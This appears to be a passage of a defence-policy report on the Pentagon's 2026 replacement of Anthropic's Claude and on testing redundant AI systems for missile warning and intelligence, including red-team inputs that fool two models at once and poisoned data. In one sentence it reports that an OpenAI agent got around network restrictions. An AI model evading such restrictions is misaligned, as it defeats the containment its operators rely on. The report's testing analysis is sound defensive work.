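On 27 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and gave the military six months to stop using its products. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day, while American analysts were still using Claude. In a memo of 6 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, ordered commanders to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. She would consider exemptions only for critical activities where "no viable alternative exists", according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon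 memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. The rule is understandable, but it gives the offices that have prepared least the strongest case for staying dependent.

### Why the removal took seven months

The deadline moved twice. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reconstructs most of the dates from internal memos.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
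|---|---|
| 27 February | Hegseth sets a six-month limit, which would end on 27 August |
| 6 March | The first memo allows 180 days, until 2 September |
| 2 April | A second memo restarts the 180 days, which now end on 29 September |
| May | The Pentagon announces agreements with seven other companies for classified networks |
| 21 May | The Air Force issues its own removal order |
| 9 July | The Air Force Research Laboratory tells contractors to report all uses by 1 August and remove them by 1 September |
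| 10 September | Michael says about 90% of the work has moved |
| 5 October | The Pentagon says it has stopped using Anthropic's products |

Replacing the model was apparently quick. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another was simple (*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*). Passing the order down took much of the time. The Air Force laboratory wrote to its contractors on 9 July, 98 days into the second memo's 180-day period, although some contractors seem to have heard earlier.

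The contractors then had to find out where they were using Claude, including inside other companies' software. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, told Reuters that contractors might also struggle to show that their software contained no open-source code from Anthropic (Alper, *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*, 2026). An up-to-date dependency map would have let them answer in days.

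The Pentagon's replacements for Anthropic's products were not ready. In mid-March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to start moving away from those used in the Iran operations, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

Michael's figure of 90% is hard to interpret because he did not say whether he was counting systems, users or tasks. If he meant systems, the last tenth could have the most complicated connections and take as long to change as all the others.

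### Two courts and two statutes

The Pentagon had based its action on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court for Northern California ruled for the company under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may compromise a national security system. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), she found that the Pentagon had misused the statute and that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements about AI.

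On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one for the Pentagon. It applied 41 U.S.C. § 4713, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product. The majority held that the statute does not require hostile intent. According to a law-firm note on Mondaq, the judges thought the way Anthropic had trained Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to the model after delivery.

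The two courts interpreted different statutes, and the appeals court did not dispute that § 3252 requires a bad motive. But Lin found that the Pentagon had acted in retaliation, while the appeals court attributed its action to the failed contract negotiations.

According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied on two pieces of evidence: Claude had declined some questions from researchers at a government agency, and Anthropic had objected that a possible operation would break its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in an article critical of the ruling, objects that Anthropic had since fixed the refusals. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent under both statutes.

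Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, warning that the ruling could discourage developers from building in safeguards, as MeriTalk reports in *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse, according to Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

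Every supplier trains its own model, and commercial language models generally refuse some requests. If the majority's reasoning means that this is enough to make a supplier a risk, a later administration could exclude the replacement on the same grounds. The court also treated the Pentagon's failure to follow the required procedure before the designation as harmless. Hegseth allowed six months to phase Claude out, but the ruling doesn't guarantee the next supplier's customers the same amount of time.

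The America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group that supported the government in court, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier's ability to withhold or alter critical technology is an operational risk even if the supplier intends no sabotage. This is correct as an engineering point, but it applies to every outside supplier, so excluding one does not remove the risk.

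### Whether the replacements are as good

In February a senior administration official told Axios that the models competing with Claude "are just behind" in specialised government uses. In September Michael said that military users of Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. He was passing on other people's opinions, and he had an interest in the transition looking successful. Both statements could be true, since the competitors had half a year to improve.

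Users' accounts are less favourable. The Indian Express reported that Pentagon staff, former officials and contractors told Reuters in May that they were reluctant to give up Anthropic's tools, which they considered superior. In early October, people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the Pentagon had still been using Claude the week before, in intelligence work and in operations against Iran. They also said it was embedded in Maven, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. This is hard to reconcile with Michael's statement in September that all Maven work had moved "months ago". He may have meant only the main installation, or one account may be wrong.

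A replacement can disappoint users even if its model is just as good. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems. The official was describing the unclassified GenAI.mil platform and blamed its missing connections. GenAI.mil could not read the official's inbox, and the official could not build agents on it or reach it from other software.

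These are all opinions, and none gives an error rate. Users may prefer a faster, more fluent model even if it is wrong more often. The Pentagon could find out which model makes fewer errors at any one function by giving the old and new models the same test.

### Claude and nuclear command

Alper reports that the memo of 6 March told officials to prioritise systems supporting critical missions such as nuclear weapons and ballistic missile defence. The press accounts of the memo document no specific use of Claude in those systems, or in NC3 generally. An official might list nuclear weapons first because a failure there would be the worst, without knowing whether Claude was in use there. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that Claude worked on top of existing software, much like a chatbot, and had no connection to weapons.

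The evidence of indirect influence is better. A source who had seen a demonstration of Maven told the BBC that officials often used it to compile one-page briefs, which then went up the chain of command. In a crisis, such a brief could shape how leaders interpret a missile warning. Losing the model used to compile these briefs could therefore affect a nuclear decision even if no NC3 system had used the model.

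### Interfaces, prompts and test sets

An armed force that owns everything around the model can do most of the work of replacing it ahead of time. This includes the *interface*, the format in which other programs send requests and receive answers. If 40 applications send requests in the supplier's own format, changing supplier means rewriting and retesting all of them. If they instead use a format that the armed force controls, and a small adapter program translates it for the current model, the force has to replace only the adapter.

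The adapter is a new shared component, like the converter in the warning cell, and a fault in it could affect all 40 applications. It should be simple enough to test thoroughly, and the most critical functions should have their own adapters. If a contractor owns the interface, the armed force could change models easily but would depend on that contractor, which would be hard to replace.

Prompts, the standing instructions that tell a language model how to do its job, need more work to carry over to a replacement model. Staff usually adjust them by trial and error until one model behaves well, and another model may respond differently to the same words. It helps to record why each instruction exists. Staff can easily adapt and test an instruction whose purpose is clear, such as "Never write 'confirmed' unless two sensors agree", but not one that was added to prevent a mistake nobody remembers.

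Some stored data will not work with a replacement model. Many search tools use a model to turn each document into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Every model produces different lists, so the replacement cannot use the old ones. An office with 50 million documents that can convert 500 a second would need about 28 hours to make new lists, provided it had kept the original documents. Extra training will not carry over either, because it changed the old model's parameters, but the armed force can reuse the training examples if it owns them.

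A test set is a collection of inputs with known answers and a rule for scoring. It should include every serious mistake that users have found in the old model. Suppliers should not see it, since a company that trained its model on the questions would get a high score without improving anything else. The set also has to be large, because with 1,000 questions, chance alone could easily make a model with a 2% error rate look as bad as one with 3%. A set of 10,000 questions would normally show the difference.

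### Rights to keep using a model

A supplier can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but if the model runs on the armed force's computers, the main obstacle to continued use is the licence. The contract can give the armed force the right to keep running a particular version for a fixed period after the agreement ends. To use that right, the armed force needs a copy of the model's parameters, the software that runs them and the documentation. A supplier that will not hand these over may accept *escrow*, in which a third party holds the copy and releases it under agreed conditions.

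The contract should guarantee access to the old model for at least as long as it takes to replace it. If approving a new model takes 90 days and retraining the operators takes another 30, the guarantee should cover 120 days. A longer period is less useful than it seems, because security flaws in the old model may go unfixed.

Such rights would not have solved the Pentagon's problem in 2026. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the government gave up its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the deployed version of Claude, so Anthropic may have had no technical means of stopping it. But the customer had ordered the removal, and a licence does not help users whose own superiors have banned the product. Rights to run a model also do not change its behaviour, so it would still refuse whatever it was trained to refuse.

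In June 2026 President Trump issued a memorandum on AI in national security that addressed part of this problem. It orders agencies to end contracts with any company that tries to restrict how the government uses its AI, with waivers for pressing needs. Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (2026) quotes Jessica Tillipman, a procurement lawyer at George Washington University, who thinks the memorandum is mainly about dependence on single suppliers. She says agencies still have to put the policy into individual contracts. The memorandum gives suppliers less power over how the military uses their models, but it also makes agencies more likely to lose a supplier after a disagreement. An agency that follows it without preparing an alternative could end up worse off.

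### Authorising the alternative in advance

A model needs security approval before it can run on a classified network. This used to take 18 months or longer, but newer suppliers said in May that the military had cut it to less than three months, according to The Indian Express. The figure comes from companies that benefited from the faster process, and it does not show whether reviewers worked faster or checked less.

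Three months is still far too long for a warning function, or for most intelligence work in a crisis, so a replacement has to be approved before the current system is lost. It also has to be approved for the network where it will be used. ChatGPT and Grok on GenAI.mil are approved only for sensitive unclassified data, so an analyst may not paste a secret report into them. For this reason, the Pentagon's other three AI suppliers could not serve as a classified fallback in February.

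Approvals also go out of date. Suppliers replace their models often, so the approved version may no longer be on sale when someone needs it. The armed force has to either keep a copy of that version or approve each new one. It also needs enough computers to run the replacement. If ten offices of equal size lose their model on the same day and the standby has capacity for only three, someone should already have decided which three it will serve.

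### Hot, warm and cold standby

Engineers classify standby systems by how much work remains before they can take over. The times below are order-of-magnitude estimates.

| Standby | State of the replacement | Time to take over | Suitable function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | Processes live data alongside the main system | Seconds | Missile warning |
| Warm | Installed and approved, with current data, but not in use | Minutes to hours | A daily intelligence brief |
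| Cold | Approved and available, but not installed | Days to weeks | Predicting when parts will fail |
| None | Nobody has approved or prepared one | Months | Only work that can wait that long |

The choice depends on how long the function can do without the model. The outage lasts for the sum of four periods:

Outage = time to notice + time to decide + time to start the replacement + time to check it

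Suppose an intelligence office with a warm standby needs 10 minutes to notice that its model has failed, 20 to decide to switch, 30 to start the replacement and 60 to run a short test. The outage lasts two hours, which is acceptable for a brief that can be four hours late. The warning cell can tolerate an outage of only two minutes, so it needs a hot standby, and its physics-based path already serves as one.

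If a model is wrong but still running, the time to notice the error may be longer than the other three times combined. Unlike a warm standby, a hot standby can also help reveal the error, because someone can compare its output with the main model's every day.

A standby can also fail without anyone noticing, for example when an update breaks its connection to the data. If this happens once a year and staff check the standby every 90 days, the fault lasts 45 days on average, so the standby is out of order about 12% of the time. Weekly checks reduce this to about 1%. These checks show only that the replacement starts. Removal drills test whether the whole unit can work without the main model.

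The last fallback is people working without AI, but their ability to do so can also decline. If an office has used AI to reduce a team of twelve analysts to four, the four cannot suddenly do all the work by hand, and they may be out of practice. One official told Vincent about an order forbidding staff to bring in any product they had not run through AI at least once, which was meant to make them learn the tools. An office that wants a manual fallback also needs a rule that staff regularly produce some work without AI.

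### Retraining the operators

Changing models, like updating one, can leave operators checking for the wrong things. Kahn worries that they will keep looking for Claude's mistakes while the new model makes different ones. She expects the risk of automation bias to be slightly higher after the switch. Her prediction hasn't been measured, but a simple calculation shows why it matters.

Suppose the old model makes an error in 2% of its summaries, and analysts catch 80% of these because they know what kinds of errors it tends to make. Errors remain in 0.4% of summaries. The new model makes errors in only 1.5%, but the analysts catch just 30% of them at first. Errors now remain in 1.05% of summaries, more than twice as many as before. The new model would need an error rate below about 0.6% to be as safe on its first day.

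The armed force can shorten this period by running the new model on old cases before the change and showing the analysts what it got wrong. The standby should include a list of the new model's typical errors as well as the software. For the first few weeks, a second analyst could check every summary that affects a warning or a nuclear plan. The people who built the most elaborate routines around the old model will probably need the most help, because they have more habits to unlearn.

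### What the new suppliers share

The seven companies in the May agreements were SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. The Pentagon said a wider range of suppliers would avoid vendor lock. The wider range reduces dependence on Anthropic, but it does not provide seven independent replacements for Claude.

Microsoft and Amazon host other companies' models in their cloud data centres, and Microsoft has long sold access to OpenAI's models. A unit that used ChatGPT directly and kept a Microsoft product as its standby might be using the same base model in both. Many of the companies also depend on Nvidia's chips, although Google designs its own as well.

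SpaceX's agreement and the Grok model on GenAI.mil are also not fully separate, because Grok's supplier belongs to the same group as SpaceX. Vincent calls the supplier "Starshield AI", while earlier reports call it xAI. The group also launches military satellites and sells satellite communications, so a serious dispute with it could put both an AI model and a communications link at risk.

Some layers stay the same whichever model the Pentagon chooses. Maven continues to supply the documents and images, so an error in its data would reach ChatGPT as it reached Claude. The terms of use also overlap. OpenAI had sought similar protections against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and later amended its agreement. If a future government planned a use that several companies refused, it could lose both the main model and its standby in the same week. Even without these shared layers,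 two suppliers' models may make correlated errors.

Lockheed Martin, a large defence contractor, said in March that it expected little disruption because it did not depend on a single language-model supplier "for any portion of our work". This is the right standard because it applies to each task rather than to the company as a whole. But this is the company's own claim, and confirming it would require examining the layers beneath the models.

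### Open-weight models

Some developers publish their models' parameters, also called weights, so that anyone can download and run the models. If an armed force runs such an *open-weight model* on its own computers, the developer cannot switch it off or change it without the force's knowledge. The force can keep one version for years, repeat old tests on it and train it further on secret data. This makes it a good candidate for a warm or cold standby, even if a commercial model does better in daily use.

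The armed force then has to provide the computers, engineers and security repairs itself. An adversary can download the same parameters and search for as long as it likes for inputs that fool the model, which is harder when it can reach a model only through a supplier's website. Extra training on secret data may change some of these weaknesses but will not reliably remove them. The armed force also cannot find a hidden flaw by inspecting the parameters, because nobody can yet work out from them how a large model will behave. This inability to check for hidden flaws is a strong reason not to rely on a model from a rival state for warning or intelligence.

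Open weights also do not guarantee diversity, since several contractors may adapt the same published model. They may not protect against a ban either, since Turner's remark about open-source code suggests that an order against a company can extend to material it has given away.

### When a supplier pauses its own models

A supplier may also stop a model because it no longer considers it safe. In September 2026, after one of its agents got around network restrictions, OpenAI said it would pause training, evaluation and some inference (running a finished model to get answers) for its most capable models. The pause covered inference in which a model uses tools, such as other programs or a web browser. That same month, the Pentagon was completing its move from Claude to models from OpenAI and others.

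For a military user, a pause in training delays the next model but leaves the current one working, while a pause in inference can remove a service that people are using. A pause would probably disrupt a plain chat service less than an agent that searches databases and runs programs. OpenAI's wording leaves unclear whether the models it paused included any military product, so the episode is not evidence of a military outage or proof that military users are protected.

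A contract can deal with this in advance. It should require the supplier to say at once which deployed versions a pause covers and whether the reason for the pause applies to them. If it does, the armed force may not want to keep running the model, even if it has the legal right to. The contract should also state who can approve continued use, because an officer is badly placed during a crisis to judge a safety problem that the developer has only just found.

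An ordinary contract usually ends after months of notice, but a pause may begin within hours, so the designer should choose a level of standby that lets the replacement take over that quickly. The replacement should come from another supplier and use a different base model. Even then, both suppliers might discover the same problem, or a government might order all suppliers to stop, so the final fallback for functions that cannot wait should be conventional software or trained people.

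## Testing whether the redundancy is real

A second system or a standby is useful only if it works when the main system fails. The dependency map and the failure equations predict whether it will, but they rest on assumptions about components that may never have failed in use. Five tests can check these predictions. Most need only a copy of the network and don't disrupt anyone's work. Removal drills interrupt a unit's work, so they should wait until the systems have passed the other four tests.

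### Joint errors on labelled cases

Testers start by running both systems on the same cases with known answers and counting how often both are wrong. The cases should resemble the mission and include many faint tracks, unusual flight paths and sensor faults. Testers should count missed warnings and false alarms separately.

Suppose models A and B each process 10,000 recorded or simulated missile launches, and the network raises an alarm if either model reports a missile. A misses 200 launches and B misses 300. If the models failed independently, both would miss about 200 × 300 ÷ 10,000 = 6 of the same launches, but the testers find 90 launches that both missed.

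| | B detects the missile | B misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A detects the missile | 9,590 | 210 | 9,800 |
| A misses it | 110 | 90 | 200 |
| Total | 9,700 | 300 | 10,000 |

Model B catches 110 of the 200 cases that model A misses, or 55%. An independent model with B's accuracy would have caught 194, or 97%. A and B both miss the remaining 45%, which gives the designer a measured value to use in the beta-factor model instead of a guess.

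The precision of this result depends more on how many launches A misses than on the total number of cases. With 200 misses, the 95% interval for B's catch rate runs from about 48% to 62%. If A had missed only ten launches and B had caught six of them, the interval would run from about 26% to 88%, which is too wide to be much use.

Before the test, the designer should set a limit on how often both models can fail on the same case. If the network can tolerate joint misses on 0.5% of launches, this pair fails the test because its joint miss rate is 0.9%. The limit should also apply to each type of case separately. Suppose that 80 of the 90 joint misses occur among 400 low-flying missiles. The pair then misses 20% of the low-flying missiles and only 0.1% of the others, and an enemy who discovers this will use low-flying missiles.

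Testers need to run a language model several times on each case because its answers vary. Tieman and Markou compared each of one model's five answers to a question with each of another model's five, for up to 25 comparisons per question. They also argue that, for AI agents, researchers should compare complete configurations, including instructions, memory and tools. Two products that look independent when their models are tested alone may fail together if both search the same documents.

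This test cannot reveal joint errors in situations its cases leave out. It also depends on correct labels. If the analysts who labelled the cases made the same mistake as both models, the testers will record both models as correct.

### Why disagreements are not enough

Labelling cases is expensive, so a contractor may propose comparing the two systems' outputs and investigating only the disagreements. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI, lists this method as "differential testing". Testers treat any inconsistency between similar programs as a sign of a fault.

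The method finds many faults with little effort, but it cannot find faults that both systems share. In the example, A and B disagree on 320 launches. Someone who assumed they were correct whenever they agreed would conclude that A misses 1.1% of launches instead of 2%, that B misses 2.1% instead of 3%, and that they never fail together. Two independent models with the same accuracy would have disagreed on 488 launches, so A and B would look more reliable than the independent pair despite having fifteen times as many joint failures.

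A third model cannot safely supply the missing labels, because it may share the same errors. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each combination of judging model and judged model against cases with known answers. Having people check a random sample of the agreements takes less work. In the example, 300 randomly chosen agreements would include about three joint errors, with about a 94% chance of finding at least one.

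### Corrupting shared inputs

The next test checks whether the network behaves as its dependency map predicts. Testers go through the components on the map one at a time, making each produce false output, then late output, then no output.

If testers insert a fake missile at the fusion model's converter, the redesigned warning cell should report "unresolved", because the physics-based path has its own converter. If the cell reports a confirmed missile instead, the two paths must share something that is missing from the map. For example, the physics-based software may take its time stamps from the fusion model's converter, and nobody recorded the connection because it carries no sensor data.

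The cell passes if no single corrupted component leads it to confirm a missile that does not exist or to rule out one that does. If the designer already knows of an exception, such as test data that enters before the feeds split, the cell needs a separate safeguard. Even a perfect result covers only the components the testers know about and the kinds of corruption they thought of, so it cannot rule out a failure caused by a shared base model that neither supplier has disclosed.

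These tests have to run on a copy of the network with no connection to other command posts. NORAD's false alarm of November 1979 began when simulated attack data reached a live display.

### Attacks that work on both systems

A low rate of accidental joint errors does not rule out an attack that defeats both systems. To look for one, a team playing the adversary collects inputs that fool the main system and gives them, unchanged, to the second. Suppose 30 of 200 such inputs (15%) also fool the second system. The testers need a comparison to interpret this figure, such as 200 inputs altered just as strongly but at random. If 30 of those fool the second system too, it is probably just sensitive to poor data, and the attack itself has not carried over.

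The team should then search for inputs designed from the start to fool both systems, as a capable adversary would. The designer can require the pair to give a correct or "unresolved" answer to every attack the team can devise with an agreed amount of time and access. A failure is strong evidence of a shared weakness, but a pass is much weaker evidence that none exists, because a few testers working for a month may miss what a hostile state would find in five years.

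The Pentagon's manual requires tests of a system's ability to survive attack to include poisoned data and inputs designed to deceive the model. The Federation of American Scientists memo goes further in one respect by recommending that simulated attacks test the behavior of both the operators and the AI.

### Repeating the tests after every update

An update that improves one model can make the pair less reliable. Suppose that, in a test of 10,000 launches, a new version of B misses 250 instead of 300, but the number missed by both A and B rises from 90 to 120. B's supplier could accurately report that its model had improved, even though the rate at which both models miss a launch had risen from 0.9% to 1.2%. The new version should therefore have to pass the whole joint-error test, with the same limits as before.

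A program's past reliability does not automatically carry over after a repair. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that nothing limits how much harm the fault may do. The only way they see to regain confidence is to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure caused by the repair.

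The Pentagon's manual extends retesting to new sensors and data feeds, and asks testers to consider the effects of compressing a model or converting it for different hardware. Testers must also watch for gradual changes in the incoming data, which can make an unchanged model less accurate.

Developers who repeatedly see test results will gradually fit their models to the test. The manual therefore requires a separate set of test cases that developers never see and that shares no examples with the training data. This set should grow over time. Updating only one of a pair of systems at a time also helps, because testers can compare its new behaviour with that of the unchanged system.

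### Removal drills

In a removal drill, testers switch off the main system without telling the unit that uses it. They record how long people take to notice, how long they take to resume work, and how good their decisions are in the meantime. The testers need scenarios with known right answers to compare these decisions with those the unit makes when everything works. In a second drill, testers leave the main system running but make its outputs wrong.

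The two drills can give very different results. The table shows invented figures for 30 simulator sessions of each drill with crews from the redesigned warning cell, which has two minutes to report.

| | Main system off | Main system running but wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to detection | 4 seconds | 70 seconds |
| Median time to recovery | 15 seconds | 95 seconds |
| Correct or "unresolved" report within two minutes | 29 of 30 | 16 of 30 |

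A designer who ran only the first drill would conclude that the fallback works. But a crew that answered "unresolved" every time would score 30 out of 30 in both columns, so the testers also have to run sessions in which nothing is wrong and set a maximum number of unresolved reports for those sessions.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, a 2023 study for the US State Department, McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues warn that people who use an AI system for a long time may come to notice only its very obvious malfunctions. The wrong outputs used in a drill should therefore include subtle errors, such as a track with the right speed but the wrong heading. An hour without AI is unlikely to reveal whether analysts are out of practice at working by hand, so an intelligence office should sometimes work without its main model for several days.

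In an office that writes summaries, testers could plant 20 errors in 200 summaries, such as a nuclear component added to a ship's manifest, and count how many the analysts catch. Somebody must hold back every product until the drill ends, because a planted error that leaves the office becomes a false intelligence report.

The time limit for passing depends on the standby level the function needs, which means seconds for missile warning and perhaps hours for a daily brief. Testers should judge the slowest recoveries as well as the median, because a single late warning can cause harm.

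Drills can mislead in two ways. Crews are more suspicious just after a drill, so they may perform better than they would in an ordinary month. They may also learn to treat every strange alarm as a drill and dismiss a real one. Because of that risk, and because training data caused a false attack warning at NORAD in 1979, false attack data belongs only in a simulator. Testers can hide the faults among routine training sessions so that crews can't predict them. On a live network, testers should do no more than switch off the main system, and only with a supervisor ready to restore it and a second path that has already passed its tests.

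### What a failure-free test can show

Suppose the systems get through a test without a single joint failure. If p is the probability that both fail on a given case, the chance of seeing no joint failures in n cases is (1−p)ⁿ. For small p, this chance falls to 5% when n × p is about 3. After n cases without a joint failure, the designer can therefore say with 95% confidence that:

p is less than about 3/n

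Thirty perfect drills would rule out only failure rates above about 10%. To rule out a joint failure rate above one in 10,000, testers need 30,000 cases without a joint failure, and for one in a million, they need three million. These figures assume that the cases are independent of each other and come up as often in the test as in real use. Ten thousand slightly altered copies of one simulated launch provide far less evidence than 10,000 independent cases.

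A pair that only just meets its target will usually fail such a test. If two models fail together once in 10,000 cases, 30,000 cases will produce three joint failures on average, and the chance of seeing none is 5%. To have a 90% chance of passing, a pair would need a joint failure rate almost thirty times lower than the target.

Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* shows how a long record without joint failures can mislead. Suppose two versions of a program each fail about once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, they would fail together about once in ten billion hours, but suppose they actually do so once in ten million. Engineers could test them for 100 years and probably see no joint failure. If they then assumed independence, they would think the system was about 1,000 times more reliable than it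 is.

Littlewood and Strigini describe the limit in another way, by asking what an observer with no other information should believe. If a program has run for time t₀ without failing, the probability that it will run for a further time t is:

P(no failure) = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After one year without a failure, the chance of a second year without one is 50%, and the chance of ten more is about 9%.

The obstacle is smaller for software that people use rarely but can test quickly. In Butler and Finelli's calculation, testing a program that receives ten inputs a second to their standard would take more than a million years. For a program that receives one input a month and processes it in a tenth of a second, testing to the same standard would take 16 days. However, someone still has to check whether each answer is right. If an analyst needs ten minutes to check an intelligence summary, checking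 30,000 would take 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work.

Ashmore (2014), writing from Britain's defence laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. If they don't quantify it when they could, they may miss chances to reduce risk.

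### What the design argument must supply

If the network needs joint failures to be rarer than any practical test can show, the designer has to argue from the design itself that they are that rare. For each layer the two systems might share, the designer should explain why a fault there cannot reach both. For example, an inspector can confirm that the second path has its own converter by following the cables and reading the software. Showing that a different company trained the second model is not enough, because the two models could still share training data or a base model.

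A simple second system allows a stronger argument. Take the physics-based software in the redesigned cell, and let q be the probability that it contains any fault that could make it break its specification. The software either contains such a fault or it doesn't, whichever missile comes next. The fault's existence is therefore independent of whether the fusion model fails on that missile. In the worst case, faulty software would fail every time the fusion model did, which gives an upper limit:

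P(both fail) ≤ P(fusion model fails) × q

If the fusion model fails on 1% of cases and the designer puts q at 5%, both fail on at most 0.05% of cases. The designer can calculate this figure without observing a joint failure.

The argument is only as reliable as the value of q, which is a judgement based on inspection, exhaustive tests and mathematical proofs. Littlewood and Strigini note that proofs can contain mistakes, and that they apply to a formal description of a program and its surroundings, which may not match the real world. Multiplying the probabilities is also invalid if the designer's doubts about the two systems have a common source, such as a requirement that both teams may have misunderstood. The argument can't be used for a pair of large neural networks, because nobody can credibly claim that either may be free of faults.

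A developer may instead offer its record as evidence. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded in all ten of its previous projects, and the designer knows nothing else about it, the chance that it will succeed again is 11 in 12, or about 92%. That is far too low for a warning system. Combining such a record with a long failure-free test raises confidence, but they do not expect a dramatic improvement.

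### Testing without data from real attacks

All the tests above need realistic cases, but there are no recordings of a real nuclear missile attack, and states keep most of what they know about each other's missiles secret.

Crises are nearly as hard to represent. McDonnell and colleagues note that crises and wars are rare and usually unlike one another, so most of the available data comes from peacetime competition. The same event can also call for different responses at different times. A model trained on peacetime data might learn that a massive cyberattack could justify a nuclear response. But in the middle of a major war with thousands of casualties, an enemy's decision to use a cyberattack instead of missiles might be a step toward ending the fighting. If the model still treated the cyberattack as grounds for a nuclear response, a test set with peacetime labels would mark that dangerous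 answer as correct.

Simulation partly makes up for the shortage of real test data. The Pentagon's manual allows artificial data in the hidden test set and requires test plans to identify it. But if the testers use the developers' simulator, the test will share the models' blind spots. A separate team should build the test simulator from different assumptions about enemy missiles and sensor behaviour, even if it is cruder. Where the two simulators produce different results, only better intelligence or real flight data can resolve the difference.

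### Current requirements and proposals

An American testing manual that took effect in December 2024 already calls for parts of this programme. It applies to AI in military systems generally and mentions missile defence. Test plans must consider each model in a system and the "combined outcomes" of several models. This gives testers a basis for measuring joint errors, but the manual sets no measure or limit for them.

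As issued, it also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature. It would cover a classifier that sorts missile tracks but not a chatbot that summarises intelligence, even though a chatbot was involved in the near-boarding of the Chinese ship. In February 2025 the department added a guidebook for systems still in development, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook*. In *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, its testing office acknowledges that comprehensive testing has become difficult for many AI components and that the tools are still emerging.

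Congress has concentrated on organisation. According to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) in *The NDAA*, the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 contains nearly two dozen provisions on AI, many of them meant to speed up its adoption. The act creates a steering committee of senior Pentagon officials to develop policy on evaluating advanced AI. The committee must also propose ways to reduce the risks, according to Lawfare.

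Another provision, section 6602, requires intelligence agencies to track how well their AI performs. It also requires their chief information officer to identify widely used AI systems that other agencies could reuse, as Americans for Responsible Innovation explain in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*. Reuse saves money and may mean that each tool is tested more thoroughly. But it can also spread one system's errors across several agencies, whose reports then seem to confirm each other. Tracking each tool's accuracy separately would not reveal that these reports share the same errors.

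In June 2026, U.S. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, which the Senate referred to its Armed Services Committee. The bill would require an official at least as senior as an under secretary of defense or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs to confirm in writing that a "high-consequence" use of AI had met eight requirements. These include realistic testing, fallback procedures and instructions for switching the system off.

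The bill's definition of high-consequence uses mentions NC3, but the only nuclear uses the defense secretary would have to designate are choosing targets for nuclear weapons and launching or detonating them. Missile-warning software would apparently need a separate designation, so the bill could leave out the function in which a false output is most dangerous.

The Federation of American Scientists memo proposes a risk assessment specifically for AI in nuclear systems. It would measure how often a model invents information, using data from the military setting where the model will be used, and would examine automation bias and security. The Pentagon's AI office and STRATCOM, which know the technology and the mission, would carry out the assessments. But STRATCOM is also developing its own AI tools, so someone without a stake in them should hold the hidden test cases and decide whether a system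 passes.

| Test | US Department of Defense manual | U.S. Senate bill | Federation of American Scientists proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint errors | Combined outcomes, with no set measure | Not specified | Not specified |
| Corrupted inputs and attacks | Required | Required where feasible | Included |
| Retesting after changes | Required | Continuous monitoring | Not specified |
| Removal drill | Support for reverting to an earlier version or safer mode, but no drill | Fallback procedures, but no drill | Realistic tests with operators, but no drill |

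A system could satisfy all three and still have a backup that fails on the same inputs as the main model. A designer can prevent this without waiting for new rules. The manual already directs testers to seek access to training data and trained models through the contract. The same contract can set a limit on joint errors and require the supplier to support removal drills.
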